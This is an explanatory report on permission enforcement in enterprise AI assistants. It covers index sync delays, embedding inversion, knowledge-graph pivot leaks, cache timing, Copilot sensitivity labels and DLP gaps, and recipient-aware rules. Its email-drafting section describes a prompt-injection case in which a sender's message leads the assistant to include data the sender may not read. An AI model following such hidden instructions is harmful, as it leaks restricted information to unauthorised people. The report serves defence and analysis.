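Suppose Azure indexes the company's files every morning at eight, and at nine Ana removes Ben from the forecast's ACL. Ben immediately loses access in SharePoint. The index still has the old list, so the assistant can use the forecast to answer Ben's questions for another 23 hours, plus however long the next run takes. If changes happen at random times, the average delay before the next run is half the interval between runs, or 12 hours for a daily run and three and a half days for a weekly one. A failed run adds another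 full interval.

The wait depends on what changed as well as on the schedule.

| Product and type of change | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|
| Azure AI Search: ACL of a SharePoint file with its own permissions | After the next successful indexing run |
| Azure AI Search: permissions a SharePoint file inherits from a folder or site | After someone requests a refresh |
| Amazon Quick: access to a SharePoint or Google Drive file, with live checks | At the next question |
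| Amazon Quick: access to a file in Amazon's S3 storage | At the next sync, every 24 hours by default |
| Gemini Enterprise, copied index: membership of a group | At the next identity sync, which can run every 30 minutes to every 7 days |
| Gemini Enterprise, copied index: deletion of a document | At the next full sync of documents, which can run every 3 hours to every 7 days |

The second row is the most dangerous, because the delay has no upper limit. If Ana removes Ben from the sales folder, Azure doesn't automatically update the files that inherit the folder's permissions. The index will still list Ben as a reader until an administrator requests a refresh, and the search results won't show the mistake. Google's schedule can also mislead administrators, who might see a sync finish every three hours and wrongly assume that everything is up to date. The more frequent incremental syncs pick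 up new and changed documents but skip deletions and changes to users and groups.

Using groups can shorten the delay. If a passage's ACL names Sales and the search service looks up Ben's groups when he asks, removing him from Sales takes effect without a change to the index. Azure appears to work this way, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. Microsoft says on its page about queries that the service fetches group membership from the directory, but elsewhere lists group membership among the changes that take effect only after a sync. The service also caches some permission information. A company that relies on fast removal should test it with a real account.

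A company that loads its own documents can also update the index as soon as someone changes an ACL. The update has to reach every passage, which for the forecast means replacing all 40 copies of the old list. Faster search layouts make this harder. In a single shared index, a revocation changes only the lists attached to the passages, but in VEDA it also changes which block the passages belong to. Ben's searches of the sales block run without a filter because he is supposed to have access to everything there, so he can still retrieve the forecast until the program moves it out of the block. Han and colleagues leave efficient updates after revocations to future work. Some changes are simpler in HoneyBee, which handles a user's departure by deleting only that person's entry from the table that directs users to indexes.

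Whatever the layout, a last permission check on the few passages about to enter the prompt would close most of the gap. If the system has chosen five passages for Ben, code can look up the current permissions of at most five documents, either at the source or in an up-to-date central record. This adds a short delay to each answer and makes the assistant depend on another service. If that service is down, the assistant has to leave the passages out or risk showing Ben the forecast.

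## What can leak when the retrieval filter works?

Restricted information can leak even if the filter makes no mistakes and every passage in Ben's prompt comes from a document he may read at that moment. The index holds a copy of every document in another form, and caches, summaries and ranking formulas may draw on everyone's files. Users can also work out facts that aren't stated outright in any document they read, and the ACLs themselves may be wrong.

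### Turning embeddings back into text

An outside firm that hosts a company's vector index may be able to recover text from the embeddings, even though they are only lists of numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023 to do this. One model guesses a text from its embedding. A program embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess, over several rounds. In its best setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

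Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. For Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. The texts and settings differ from those used in 2023, so the lower rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer. The health instructions may have been easier to recover because many used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

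Exact recovery is probably rarer for the longer passages in a company's index, but an attacker may not need every word. For all three embedding models tested, the reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning to the originals. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure whether names and figures were recovered correctly, the details that would matter in a salary table.

A small team could carry out the attack. Training its two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. Some later methods need less preparation. Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no training or leaked examples. The attacker only has to be able to send text to the same embedding model, which any paying customer can do if the model is commercial.

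It is safest to treat the index as another copy of the documents. Only the search service should be able to read the raw embeddings, and backups need the same protection. A company that deletes a file but keeps its embeddings may still hold much of the text.

Changing the embeddings before storing them is harder to get right. Adding random noise obscures the text, but also the meaning that the search relies on. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses another proposal, which multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by rescaling to a standard length.

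### Embeddings with a secret key

A more ambitious defence uses a different secret key to transform the embeddings of each group of documents. The company's server holds the keys and transforms each embedding before sending it to the outside host. When Ben asks a question, the server transforms the question's embedding with the key for the sales documents. The host then searches for the nearest stored embeddings without receiving any of the originals.

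One such transformation is a rotation. Rotating all the sales embeddings in the same way preserves the angles between them, so the search still finds the right passages. The contract embeddings have a different rotation, so they no longer line up with Ben's question, even if the contract is about the same steel.

Another transformation adds an anchor, a block of extra numbers that is the same for every document in a group. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, work out how large it must be. Let q and e be the embeddings of a question and a passage, both of length 1, and let M be the length of the anchor. Anchors for different groups are at right angles to each other, so they add M² to the similarity within a group and nothing to the similarity between groups. After rescaling, the scores are

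- same group: (q · e + M²) / (1 + M²), which is at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²)
- different groups: at most 1 / (1 + M²).

If M² is greater than 2, every passage in Ben's group scores higher than every passage outside it. With M² = 3, for example, every permitted passage scores at least 0.5 and every forbidden one scores at most 0.25.

Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. On 3,600 medical documents divided among nine groups, an unprotected search returned at least one forbidden document for every question, and about 86% of its results were forbidden. With the transformations, no results were forbidden, and the search worked about as well as before.

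However, the keys did not protect the embeddings from someone who had enough matched pairs of original and transformed embeddings. With 200 to 400 pairs, the researchers could recover the originals well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. Longer embeddings did not make this noticeably harder. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, they could also forge questions that retrieved a forbidden group's documents. One method used the same rotation for every group, so an employee could learn it from their own group's pairs and needed only one pair from the target group.

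These attacks assume that an employee colludes with the host to get the pairs, and that the forger can send questions to the index without going through the company's server. These are strong assumptions, but a company uses keys because it doesn't fully trust the host. Even without an accomplice, pairs or keys, the host could sort the stored embeddings into their groups almost perfectly. This reveals how many groups there are and how much each one holds, but not the documents' contents.

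Nouyep and colleagues suggest checking that each transformed question came from the company's server, and changing the keys periodically. They did not test either remedy, and changing a key requires transforming that group's embeddings again. Where the embeddings themselves must stay secret, they suggest cryptographic search may be a better choice.

### Links that lead to forbidden documents

Some retrieval systems add a knowledge graph, a network that connects passages to the people, companies and products they mention. Suppose the sales forecast and the supplier contract name the same steel supplier. Ben asks about steel sales, and the filter correctly gives him a passage from the forecast. The system then follows a link from that passage to the supplier, and another from the supplier to the contract. If it doesn't check permissions as it follows these links, it adds the contract to Ben's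 prompt.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) compares this to a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The program that follows the links can read the whole graph, no matter who is asking. Thornton measured the effect on three collections, each divided among departments or industries. Ordinary search with a filter returned nothing forbidden on any of them. The table shows the results when the system also followed links.

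| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden items | Forbidden items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 334 of 350 | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 139 of 200 | 7.1 |
| US company filings | 17 of 200 | 0.4 |

The 350 questions about the invented company were ordinary ones, not written to exploit the links. Shared employees were the most common named connection, but in about half of the leaking questions, the only connections were things like dates, sums of money and generic terms. Removing a few well-known names from the graph therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

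The measure counts anything from another department as forbidden, even if it is labeled public. About 92% of the Enron emails were labeled public, so the share of questions that exposed anything harmful may be far below 70%. But the same mechanism would work just as well on a salary record.

Checking the department and sensitivity of every item reached through the graph reduced the leaks to zero on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. On the invented documents, the average number of items per question fell from 110 to 56, still far more than the 10 from ordinary search. The check also discarded every entry for a shared person or company, because those entries belonged to no department.

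Thornton's program followed links until it had collected 100 items, and only then checked permissions. Forbidden passages could therefore displace permitted ones, so Ben's results could still depend slightly on files he can't read. Checking permissions before following each link would prevent this.

The links may be secret too. A link between the company and a law firm that specialises in takeovers could reveal a takeover plan even if no document text leaks. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph-based systems may leak less raw text than ordinary ones but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of names and relationships. A company can attach to each link the ACL of the passage it came from. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) uses similar records to limit the influence of untrusted writers, and its filtered search took about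 0.05 seconds or less on three test graphs. A link that appears in several documents needs a separate record for each, so that Ben can follow it if he is allowed to read any one of them.

### Answers saved for the next person

To save time and money, an assistant may store its answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose Ana asks how much Chloe earns, and the assistant saves the answer. When Ben asks for Chloe's salary, the assistant matches his question to Ana's and returns the saved answer. The retrieval filter never runs, because the assistant doesn't search any documents.

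Microsoft offers a cache of this kind in Azure API Management, a gateway between applications and models. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can divide the cache by user or group to control access across users, but this setting is optional. Microsoft's example divides the cache by the caller's subscription, which would probably not separate employees who use the same internal application.

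A separate cache for each person is safe but allows less reuse. The system can instead record which documents it used for each answer, and reuse the answer only for people who currently have permission to read all of them. Ben could then receive an answer that the system wrote for Ana from the forecast and the playbook, but not one that used the salary table.

Some caches already do part of this work, though not to enforce permissions. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that searches again for each new question to catch wrong or outdated answers. It reuses a saved answer only if the search finds mostly the same passages and they support the answer. If that search uses Ben's permissions, it won't find the salary table, and the system will probably reject the saved answer. But a large overlap doesn't prove that Ben may read every passage behind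 the saved answer. *FinCacheServe* (2026) links each saved answer to its evidence and document versions, so a permission check could use the same records.

A fast reply can also leak information, because it suggests that somebody has recently asked a similar question. A saved answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one requires a full run of the model. *Mirage* (2026) presents a defence that detects rapid bursts of nearly identical questions about many different people or things, and delays the replies. In tests, three attacks did no better than guessing against this defence, and it did not slow any ordinary questions. Separate caches also prevent people from learning about each other's questions through timing, and are the simpler choice if a company can afford the extra model runs.

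### Summaries and word counts drawn from everyone's files

GraphRAG, a method for answering questions about a whole collection, divides the knowledge graph into clusters and has a model summarise each cluster in advance. Like any derived text, a summary takes the join of its sources' labels. If one cluster covers all five of the small company's documents, only Ana may read the summary, even if most of it is about holidays.

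The company could prepare separate summaries for each set of permissions, but *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that GraphRAG's summaries already take a lot of computation to build and refresh. In one test in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, making summaries for one party took about 46 calls to a model with 72 billion parameters. At that rate, 500 sets of permissions would need 23,000 calls, and a large company's graph would need more calls for each set. It is often more practical to write a summary when someone asks for it, using only passages that person may read.

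Ranking formulas combine information from many documents too. Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, because a file that contains a rare word from the query is more likely to be relevant. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, showed that these weights can reveal what is in forbidden files. If N is the number of files and n is the number that contain a word, the word's weight is

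log₂(N / n).

Suppose the company has 1,024 files and Ben writes a note containing the word "merger". He searches for that word, and the filter correctly shows him only his own note. If no other file contains the word, the word's weight is log₂(1,024 / 1) = 10. But if Ben can tell from the note's score that the weight is 7, he can work out that 1,024 / 2⁷ = 8 files contain the word, including seven that he can't read.

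Hiding the scores is not enough, because the order of the results also depends on the weights. In a worked example, Büttcher and Clarke showed that a user who could create 2,000 files could work out that a count was between 10,990 and 11,111, when the true count was 11,000. They also warned that if a system ranks results for exact phrases in this way, someone could eventually reconstruct a whole file word by word.

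The remedy is to calculate the weights from only the files the user may read. Büttcher and Clarke tested this on 528,155 files. For a user who could read everything, searches took 54% longer when the index came from disk and 74% longer when it was already in memory. For a user who could read only a tenth of the files, searches were 18% faster from disk and 36% faster from memory, because the program had fewer files to score.

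This old result matters again because many retrieval systems now combine embeddings with keyword search, as Mu and colleagues report. Embedding similarity doesn't have the same problem because it depends only on the question and the passage. An assistant also reveals less to Ben than a search page does, especially if it shows no scores or ranked list of sources.

### What users can work out

Sometimes the existence of a document is itself secret. The title "Closure of the Leeds office" reveals sensitive information even to someone who can't open the file. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, points out that membership inference can reveal whether a particular item is in a system's document store, as well as whether it is in a model's training data. In one method described in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an attacker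 asks questions that the system can answer correctly only if it has the document.

This method shouldn't tell Ben anything about the salary table, because a working filter keeps the table out of any of his answers. The method is more dangerous when a system is allowed to use a document to answer people who aren't allowed to see it. For example, a hospital might offer the public a chatbot that draws on past cases without naming anyone. If someone can tell from its answers that a certain person's record is in the store, they also learn that the hospital treated that person.

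In a company, the messages around an answer are a more likely source of such leaks. If Ben asks about "the Leeds project" and the assistant offers him a choice between "Leeds refurbishment" and "Leeds closure", he learns the secret from the second name. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore requires the system to check permissions before it shows a user any possible matches. It also covers questions that are only partly permitted. The system can refuse, ask the user to narrow the question, or answer the permitted part and explain that it has left something out. Like AC-LoRA's hint, the explanation helps people request access but confirms that restricted information exists. If that matters, the system should respond the same way whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist.

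Users can also combine facts that they may read into one that they may not. Suppose the sales forecast puts total pay for Ana, Ben and Chloe at 180,000, and the sales playbook says that Ana and Ben earn 65,000 each on average. Ben may read both documents, and a subtraction gives him Chloe's salary:

180,000 − 2 × 65,000 = 50,000.

The filter has worked correctly. Information-flow labels wouldn't help either, because both sources are open to Ana and Ben, so the join of their labels also allows both to read the result. The labels track where information came from, and none of it came from the salary table. Ben could have done the subtraction by hand, but only if he noticed that the two figures belonged together. An assistant can find both passages and do the subtraction in response to a single question.

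Bodea and colleagues list eight kinds of attack, none of which specifically concerns combining permitted passages in this way. A company can restrict one of the figures, but this also hides it from people who need it for other work. It can also forbid the assistant to use both documents in the same answer, but Ben can ask for the figures separately and do the subtraction himself. Nobody can list every combination in advance, so this kind of protection is realistic only for a few facts that the company has decided matter most.

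### Documents shared with too many people

A filter applies the ACLs as they are, including any mistakes in them. Microsoft says that its 365 Copilot assistant works under the user's identity and respects all current access permissions, so it can draw on a file that someone has accidentally shared too widely.

This problem, known as oversharing, is older than language models, but assistants make it more serious. An overshared salary table might have sat unnoticed for years in a folder that Chloe had no reason to open. With an assistant, she can simply ask what a sales manager earns and may get the answer without realising she shouldn't have it.

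Microsoft offers an assessment that looks for overshared data and recommends changes. Site owners can review who has access and remove people who don't need it, and administrators can apply sensitivity labels automatically. Microsoft sells both the assistant and the tools that prepare files for it, so its guidance is better evidence that oversharing is a recognised problem than of how common it is.

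Administrators can also keep selected content out of Copilot's answers. This limits the damage quickly but leaves the ACL wrong, so anyone who finds the file can still open it. Reviewing access fixes the cause but takes time from the people who know what each file is for. Reviewers could start with files that have a strict sensitivity label and a very wide ACL, since at least one is probably a mistake. That would miss the salary table if nobody had labelled it.

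## What happens to a sensitivity label when an assistant reads the document?

A company may want to keep an assistant from using some documents that the person asking is allowed to open. An access control list (ACL) can't express that rule, but a sensitivity label can. Microsoft is a useful test of how well this works because it makes the software that manages the labels (Purview), the office programs, and the assistant that has to follow the labels (Microsoft 365 Copilot).

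### What a label contains

A Purview label has a name, such as Confidential, and a priority number that an administrator assigns. It may add a header or footer to the document, and it may encrypt the file and set what each reader can do with it.

Administrators can't tell from a label's name which of these protections are switched on. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises them to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot applies to it before they promise the legal department that Copilot can't read a file. If the label grants full rights and no such rule applies, Copilot will summarise a file marked Highly Confidential like any other.

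### Permission to view and permission to copy

Encryption lets a label grant separate usage rights for viewing, printing, forwarding and so on. The two that matter most to an assistant are VIEW, which lets someone open the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text out of it. These rights are much older than Copilot, but Microsoft now uses EXTRACT to decide whether Copilot may show someone text from an encrypted file, which makes sense because a summary is a way of copying text out.

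Suppose Ana encrypts the supplier contract and gives Chloe the VIEW usage right but not EXTRACT. Chloe can read the contract in Word, but she can't use Copilot while the contract is open. If she asks about it in Copilot Chat, she may get a link to the file but no summary.

Administrators can easily grant EXTRACT without noticing. The standard Editor permission and the Encrypt-Only option for email both include it, but Do Not Forward does not. Whoever encrypts a file keeps every right to it, so Copilot can still summarise the contract for Ana.

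Copilot can't read files protected with Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for a company's most sensitive data, even when the user has one open. For other encrypted files, Microsoft states in its April 2026 documentation that Copilot honours the EXTRACT right however it was applied, but also lists an exception. If a user restricts a file separately from its label, Copilot Chat can return the text to people who have only the VIEW right. Copilot in Edge can also use an encrypted document in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the company uses DLP in Edge.

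### A rule for the assistant alone

Since November 2024, Microsoft has let companies write DLP policies that stop Copilot from processing items with particular labels. The administrator selects Copilot as the place where the policy applies, lists the labels and chooses to block processing. If B is the set of blocked labels, Copilot may use document d to answer user u only if

- u may open d,
- u has EXTRACT on d, if d is encrypted, and
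- the label of d is not in B.

In the small company, the conditions might work out like this.

| Document | Person asking | May open it? | May Copilot use its text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday calendar, labelled General | Chloe | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier contract, encrypted, VIEW only for Chloe | Chloe | Yes | No |
| Salary table, with a label in B | Ana | Yes | No |
| Salary table, with a label in B | Ben | No | No |

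Ana can read, copy and print the salary table, but Copilot still can't summarise it for her. There are good reasons for this. In Microsoft's example, a company blocks two labels to keep private information and data covered by European privacy law out of summaries. Sandhu made the older argument that an organisation can trust a person with a secret without trusting the software that person uses. Copilot may put a salary in a memo to the sales team because it seems relevant, which Ana knows not to do.

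The policy doesn't hide a blocked document's title, because the document can still appear among the sources that Copilot cites. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so if an administrator blocks a label in an emergency, the block may not work at once.

DLP can also check what the user types. If a prompt contains a credit card number, for example, a policy can stop Copilot from answering, or let it answer but block web searches.

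A separate setting on the label stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's content to Copilot and Microsoft's other online analysis services. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that the setting isn't in the Purview portal, so administrators have to type a command to set it. Because it also disables text predictions and some of the checks that warn people about DLP violations in the older version of Outlook, among other features, it suits a label reserved for a few very sensitive files better than a widely used one.

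### Which label the answer gets

When Copilot answers in chat, it shows the highest-priority label among the sources it used. When someone uses Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to create something from a labelled file, the new content inherits that file's label and its protection settings. If there are several source files, the new content gets the label with the highest priority.

Files that Copilot generates by itself have inherited sensitivity labels only since the release of 1 July 2026. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this inheritance with an invented company takeover. After a conversation about Highly Confidential material, he asked Copilot for a Word report, and Word showed the report as Highly Confidential although he had never chosen a label. Copilot had also written that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg points out that this sentence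 is only text from a model, so the evidence is the label that Word displays.

Choosing the highest-priority label gives the join of the labels when they form a single scale, from Public up to Highly Confidential. It can fail when labels are for different audiences. Suppose the company encrypts files labelled Sales for Ana and Ben, and files labelled Purchasing for Ana and Chloe, and Purchasing has the higher priority. Ana asks Copilot for a memo that compares the forecast, labelled Sales, with the contract, labelled Purchasing. The memo gets the Purchasing label, so Chloe can decrypt it even though it draws on the forecast, which she isn't allowed to read. The join would let only Ana decrypt it.

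Write p(a) for the priority of label a, and R(a) for the people it lets read a file. The rule is safe for any two labels a and b if

p(a) < p(b) implies R(b) ⊆ R(a).

Anyone who can read files with the stricter label should also be able to read files with the looser one. Microsoft says only that a higher number "usually" means more sensitive content. Adding a stricter label for Ana alone wouldn't fix the memo either, because Copilot chooses among the labels the sources already have.

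Many labels don't encrypt anything. A memo that inherits one of these labels doesn't inherit its sources' ACLs, so who can open it depends on where Ana saves it.

If the new text goes into a document that already has a label, the label with the higher priority again applies. Copilot replaces a lower-priority label even if a person chose it, which Microsoft's other automatic labelling doesn't do. The user can then replace the inherited label with another, so in practice Microsoft leaves declassification to whoever asked for the document.

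Sometimes Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the destination file is read-only or the administrator hasn't made the label available to that user. In the older form of inheritance, Copilot then doesn't add the text. For the files it has generated since July, according to Kusenberg, the user gets a notification and should fix the label before sharing or storing the file. Withholding the text is safer, because people ignore notifications.

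### The failure of early 2026

For at least several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails had a confidential label and their company had a DLP policy to block this.

Customers first reported this on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued a service advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw the log of alerts, reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. But Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February, and on 19 February it had still not reached all customers.

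Few people noticed the fault at first. The advisory described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a complaint about bad summaries, and the press reported it only two weeks later. The Stack notes that 21 January may be the date of the first complaint rather than the start of the fault, so the policies may have been failing before then.

Microsoft said only that this code issue let Copilot use items in the two folders despite their confidential labels, which does little to explain why the fault occurred. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reported that Microsoft didn't say how many customers the issue affected. The inbox appears to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in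 the affected folders, including messages from other people.

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

This answers the worry that Ben might have read Ana's mail, and no report suggests that he could. But it is a poor defence of the DLP policy, which makes a difference only when the user is already allowed to open the item. Otherwise, the ACL keeps Copilot out anyway. The policy could therefore fail every time without anyone seeing something they weren't already allowed to open. If a company has promised a client to keep its emails away from AI tools, a Copilot summary breaks that promise even if only the email's author sees it.

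Office 365 for IT Pros accepts that exposing drafts is arguably less serious, since nobody else has seen them, but says "a policy is a policy". Harry Mylonas, a governance specialist quoted by The Stack, argued more broadly that executives think they have done their duty once they apply a label, when their security is only as good as the supplier's latest software update. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had spread inside organisations, for example because someone pasted a summary into another message.

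A DLP rule is a deterministic check, but it only protects data on code paths that run it. Customers can test whether it works. After the fix had arrived, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company could run this test every day with a labelled message in each mail folder. Doing so would probably have caught the fault in January.

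### Places where labels don't work

Copilot's DLP policies also had a gap that was by design, unlike the email fault. Until spring 2026 they covered files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, but not files on a laptop or a network drive. This was because a component of Office looked up each file's label online using the file's web address, which local files don't have.

Microsoft announced a remedy on 19 February 2026, in message MC1234661. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Word, Excel and PowerPoint would read the label from the open file and report it themselves, so the storage location would no longer matter. Existing policies would cover the additional files unchanged. Microsoft first planned to start the rollout in late March, then in mid-April, and later moved the expected completion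 to the end of June. By 17 July, Microsoft (2026) had marked the extension as launched in its product roadmap.

Other gaps concern the type of content or the program that handles it. The table gives those in Microsoft's documentation from April 2026.

| Content or program | What doesn't work |
|---|---|
| Emails sent before 1 January 2025 | DLP policies for Copilot don't cover them |
| Calendar invitations | DLP policies for Copilot don't cover them |
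| Teams chats and meetings with a label | Copilot doesn't recognise the label, so new documents can't inherit it |
| Items in a labelled team or site | They don't take on the label of the team or site |
| Data from outside sources, through plugins or connectors | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels or encryption |
| Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels | DLP policies can't stop it from summarising labelled files |
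| Files that a user uploads with a prompt | DLP doesn't scan their contents |

The last gap is in attached files, where it is easiest to bypass a label by accident. Ana finds that Copilot won't summarise the salary table, so she attaches it to her question. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Information security and compliance, confirms that Copilot still didn't scan uploaded or linked files on 1 December 2026. Microsoft has announced a preview of this scanning, and most of the features it announced at the same conference are due to enter preview in January 2027. Companies can reduce the risk with DLP software on employees' computers, which can block files with a chosen label from going into Copilot Chat.

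A new assistant can lack protections that an older one already has. Cowork, Microsoft's newer assistant for longer tasks, had label inheritance by June 2026. But in September Microsoft (2026) still listed DLP for Cowork as in development, with a plan to let one policy cover both Copilot and Cowork. A company that had blocked Copilot from using documents with certain labels couldn't assume that the same policy would apply to Cowork.

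### Files with no label or the wrong one

A DLP rule that blocks files labelled Confidential doesn't block a confidential file that nobody has labelled. Bertram warns that administrators can't fix this by adding a final rule for all unlabelled files, because the rule needs a label to match.

Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* recommends setting up default labels before Copilot is widely used. This reduces the number of unlabelled files, but it can give a file the wrong label. If every new file starts as General, a salary table that nobody has labelled is marked General too, and it looks as though someone has checked it. If every new file starts as Confidential and the policy blocks that label, Copilot can't use even a holiday calendar until someone relabels it.

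Automatic labelling is more selective. Purview can search for recognisable patterns, such as card numbers, and use trained classifiers to identify types of document. Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that Microsoft increased the capacity of automatic labelling in November. Automatic labelling is still guesswork for a business plan with no distinctive format. If the software finds 95% of a company's 2,000 confidential files, Copilot can still use the other 100 for anyone who can open them.

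Inheritance then repeats labeling mistakes in new files. If the forecast is mislabeled General, a report that Copilot writes from it will be labeled General too, and so will a presentation based on the report. Correcting the forecast's label later doesn't correct the labels on those files, because Copilot copies the label only when it creates a file.

Microsoft also plans a control that doesn't depend on labels. It would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified their content as sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Microsoft estimates a January 2027 release. The control would help when someone forgets to add a label, but it wouldn't exclude a file that the classifier misses.

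### Copies, exports and training sets

A label is part of the file's metadata, so it survives when someone copies the whole file. Encryption also keeps working wherever the file goes. But other organisations may not be able to use the label. Copilot can read only its own organisation's labels, so if the steel supplier labels a contract Confidential before sending it, Ana's company can't count on its own DLP policy to recognise the label.

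When someone copies text out of a file, the label stays in the file's metadata. If Ben pastes a paragraph of the forecast into a chat message or a plain text file, rules that look for the label won't match it. DLP on Windows computers can warn people or stop them when they paste sensitive information into an outside chatbot such as ChatGPT, but only if it recognises the content as sensitive.

Text exported to a search index has the same problem. Microsoft can copy labels into Azure AI Search along with the content, so that assistants Microsoft's customers build respect them too. Copied labels, like copied ACLs, don't reflect changes made since the last sync.

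Training data is harder to protect. A program that collects text for fine-tuning can read each file's label and skip files with strict labels, but only before training. Under Copilot's inheritance rule, an answer takes its label from the files used to produce it, so a fact that comes from the model's weights adds no label because it has no file attached. DLP rules don't carry over to the snapshot in Microsoft's own tuning service, so a customer who relies on them has to remove the blocked documents before the service makes the snapshot.

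## What if people other than the asker will see the answer?

Checking the asker's permissions is enough only if nobody else reads the answer. Ana is allowed to read all five of the small company's documents, so a retrieval filter lets her assistant draw on any of them. If the assistant drafts an email to Ben, he receives anything it includes from those documents, whether or not he is allowed to read them. The same problem arises when an assistant writes in a shared document or posts in a group chat.

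### A rule for everyone involved

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that drafts email. When Ana asks for a reply to Ben, the assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Ben's message. Ana either reviews the draft or lets the assistant send it automatically.

Ben's message therefore affects what the assistant looks up. A malicious sender can word a message so that the reply includes information the sender isn't allowed to read, perhaps disguised so that Ana misses it. Screening messages for suspicious requests can't reliably prevent this, because Ana's manager might ask for the same revenue figure in the same words. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer, which ordinary code can check.

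Bhatt and colleagues propose that a document may enter the model's context, the text it receives before answering, only if everyone involved may read that document. If P is the set of people involved and R(d) is the reader set of document d, the model may receive d only if

P ⊆ R(d).

Everyone in P then belongs to the join of the documents' labels. Even if the model follows a hidden instruction from Ben, he could open all of its retrieved text himself.

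| Who will read the email | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana alone | All five |
| Ana and Ben | Calendar, forecast, playbook |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | Calendar |
| Ana, Ben and someone at the steel supplier | None |

Adding a recipient can shorten the list but never lengthen it. If Ben asks about steel sales and Ana copies Chloe in, the assistant can use only the information about when people are on holiday. The last row is empty because the company's ACL doesn't list anyone at the supplier, although the supplier presumably has its own copy of the contract.

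In a shared document, P includes everyone who can open it. If Ana has shared a draft plan with the whole company, the assistant may use only files that the whole company can read, even if she and Ben are the only people editing it.

The rule covers fine-tuned models too. A model tuned for Ana and Ben by the biclique method can help with an email between them, but not once Chloe is copied in. If there is no tuned model that everyone involved is allowed to use, the system has to use a general public model. That will nearly always happen when a recipient works outside the company.

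### Asking for consent

Bhatt and colleagues propose two ways to handle a document that fails the check. If Ana reviews drafts, the assistant can ask for her explicit consent to use the document. If the assistant sends email without her review, it must leave the document out.

Ana's consent is a declassification because it lets Ben read whatever the email takes from the contract, but she may not have the authority to give it. In the original example, the information comes from the user's own mailbox, but people in companies can often read files that someone else is responsible for. If Chloe negotiated the contract and promised the supplier to keep the price confidential, the assistant should probably ask Chloe before the reply goes to Ben.

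People may also approve requests out of habit. The best figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

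The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. Someone about to email a colleague may be more careful. Still, the decline with repetition is worrying, because an assistant that asks about every file a recipient can't open would ask constantly. In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so people seem to check some requests more carefully than others. That is a reason for the assistant to show Ana the finished draft with its sources and ask once.

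### Where the rule is too strict or too loose

People often have good reason to share a fact from a file with someone who can't open it. For example, a customer asks when an order will arrive, and Ana looks up the date in an internal schedule. The ACL covers only the schedule as a whole, so the rule blocks the reply or requires consent for a routine message.

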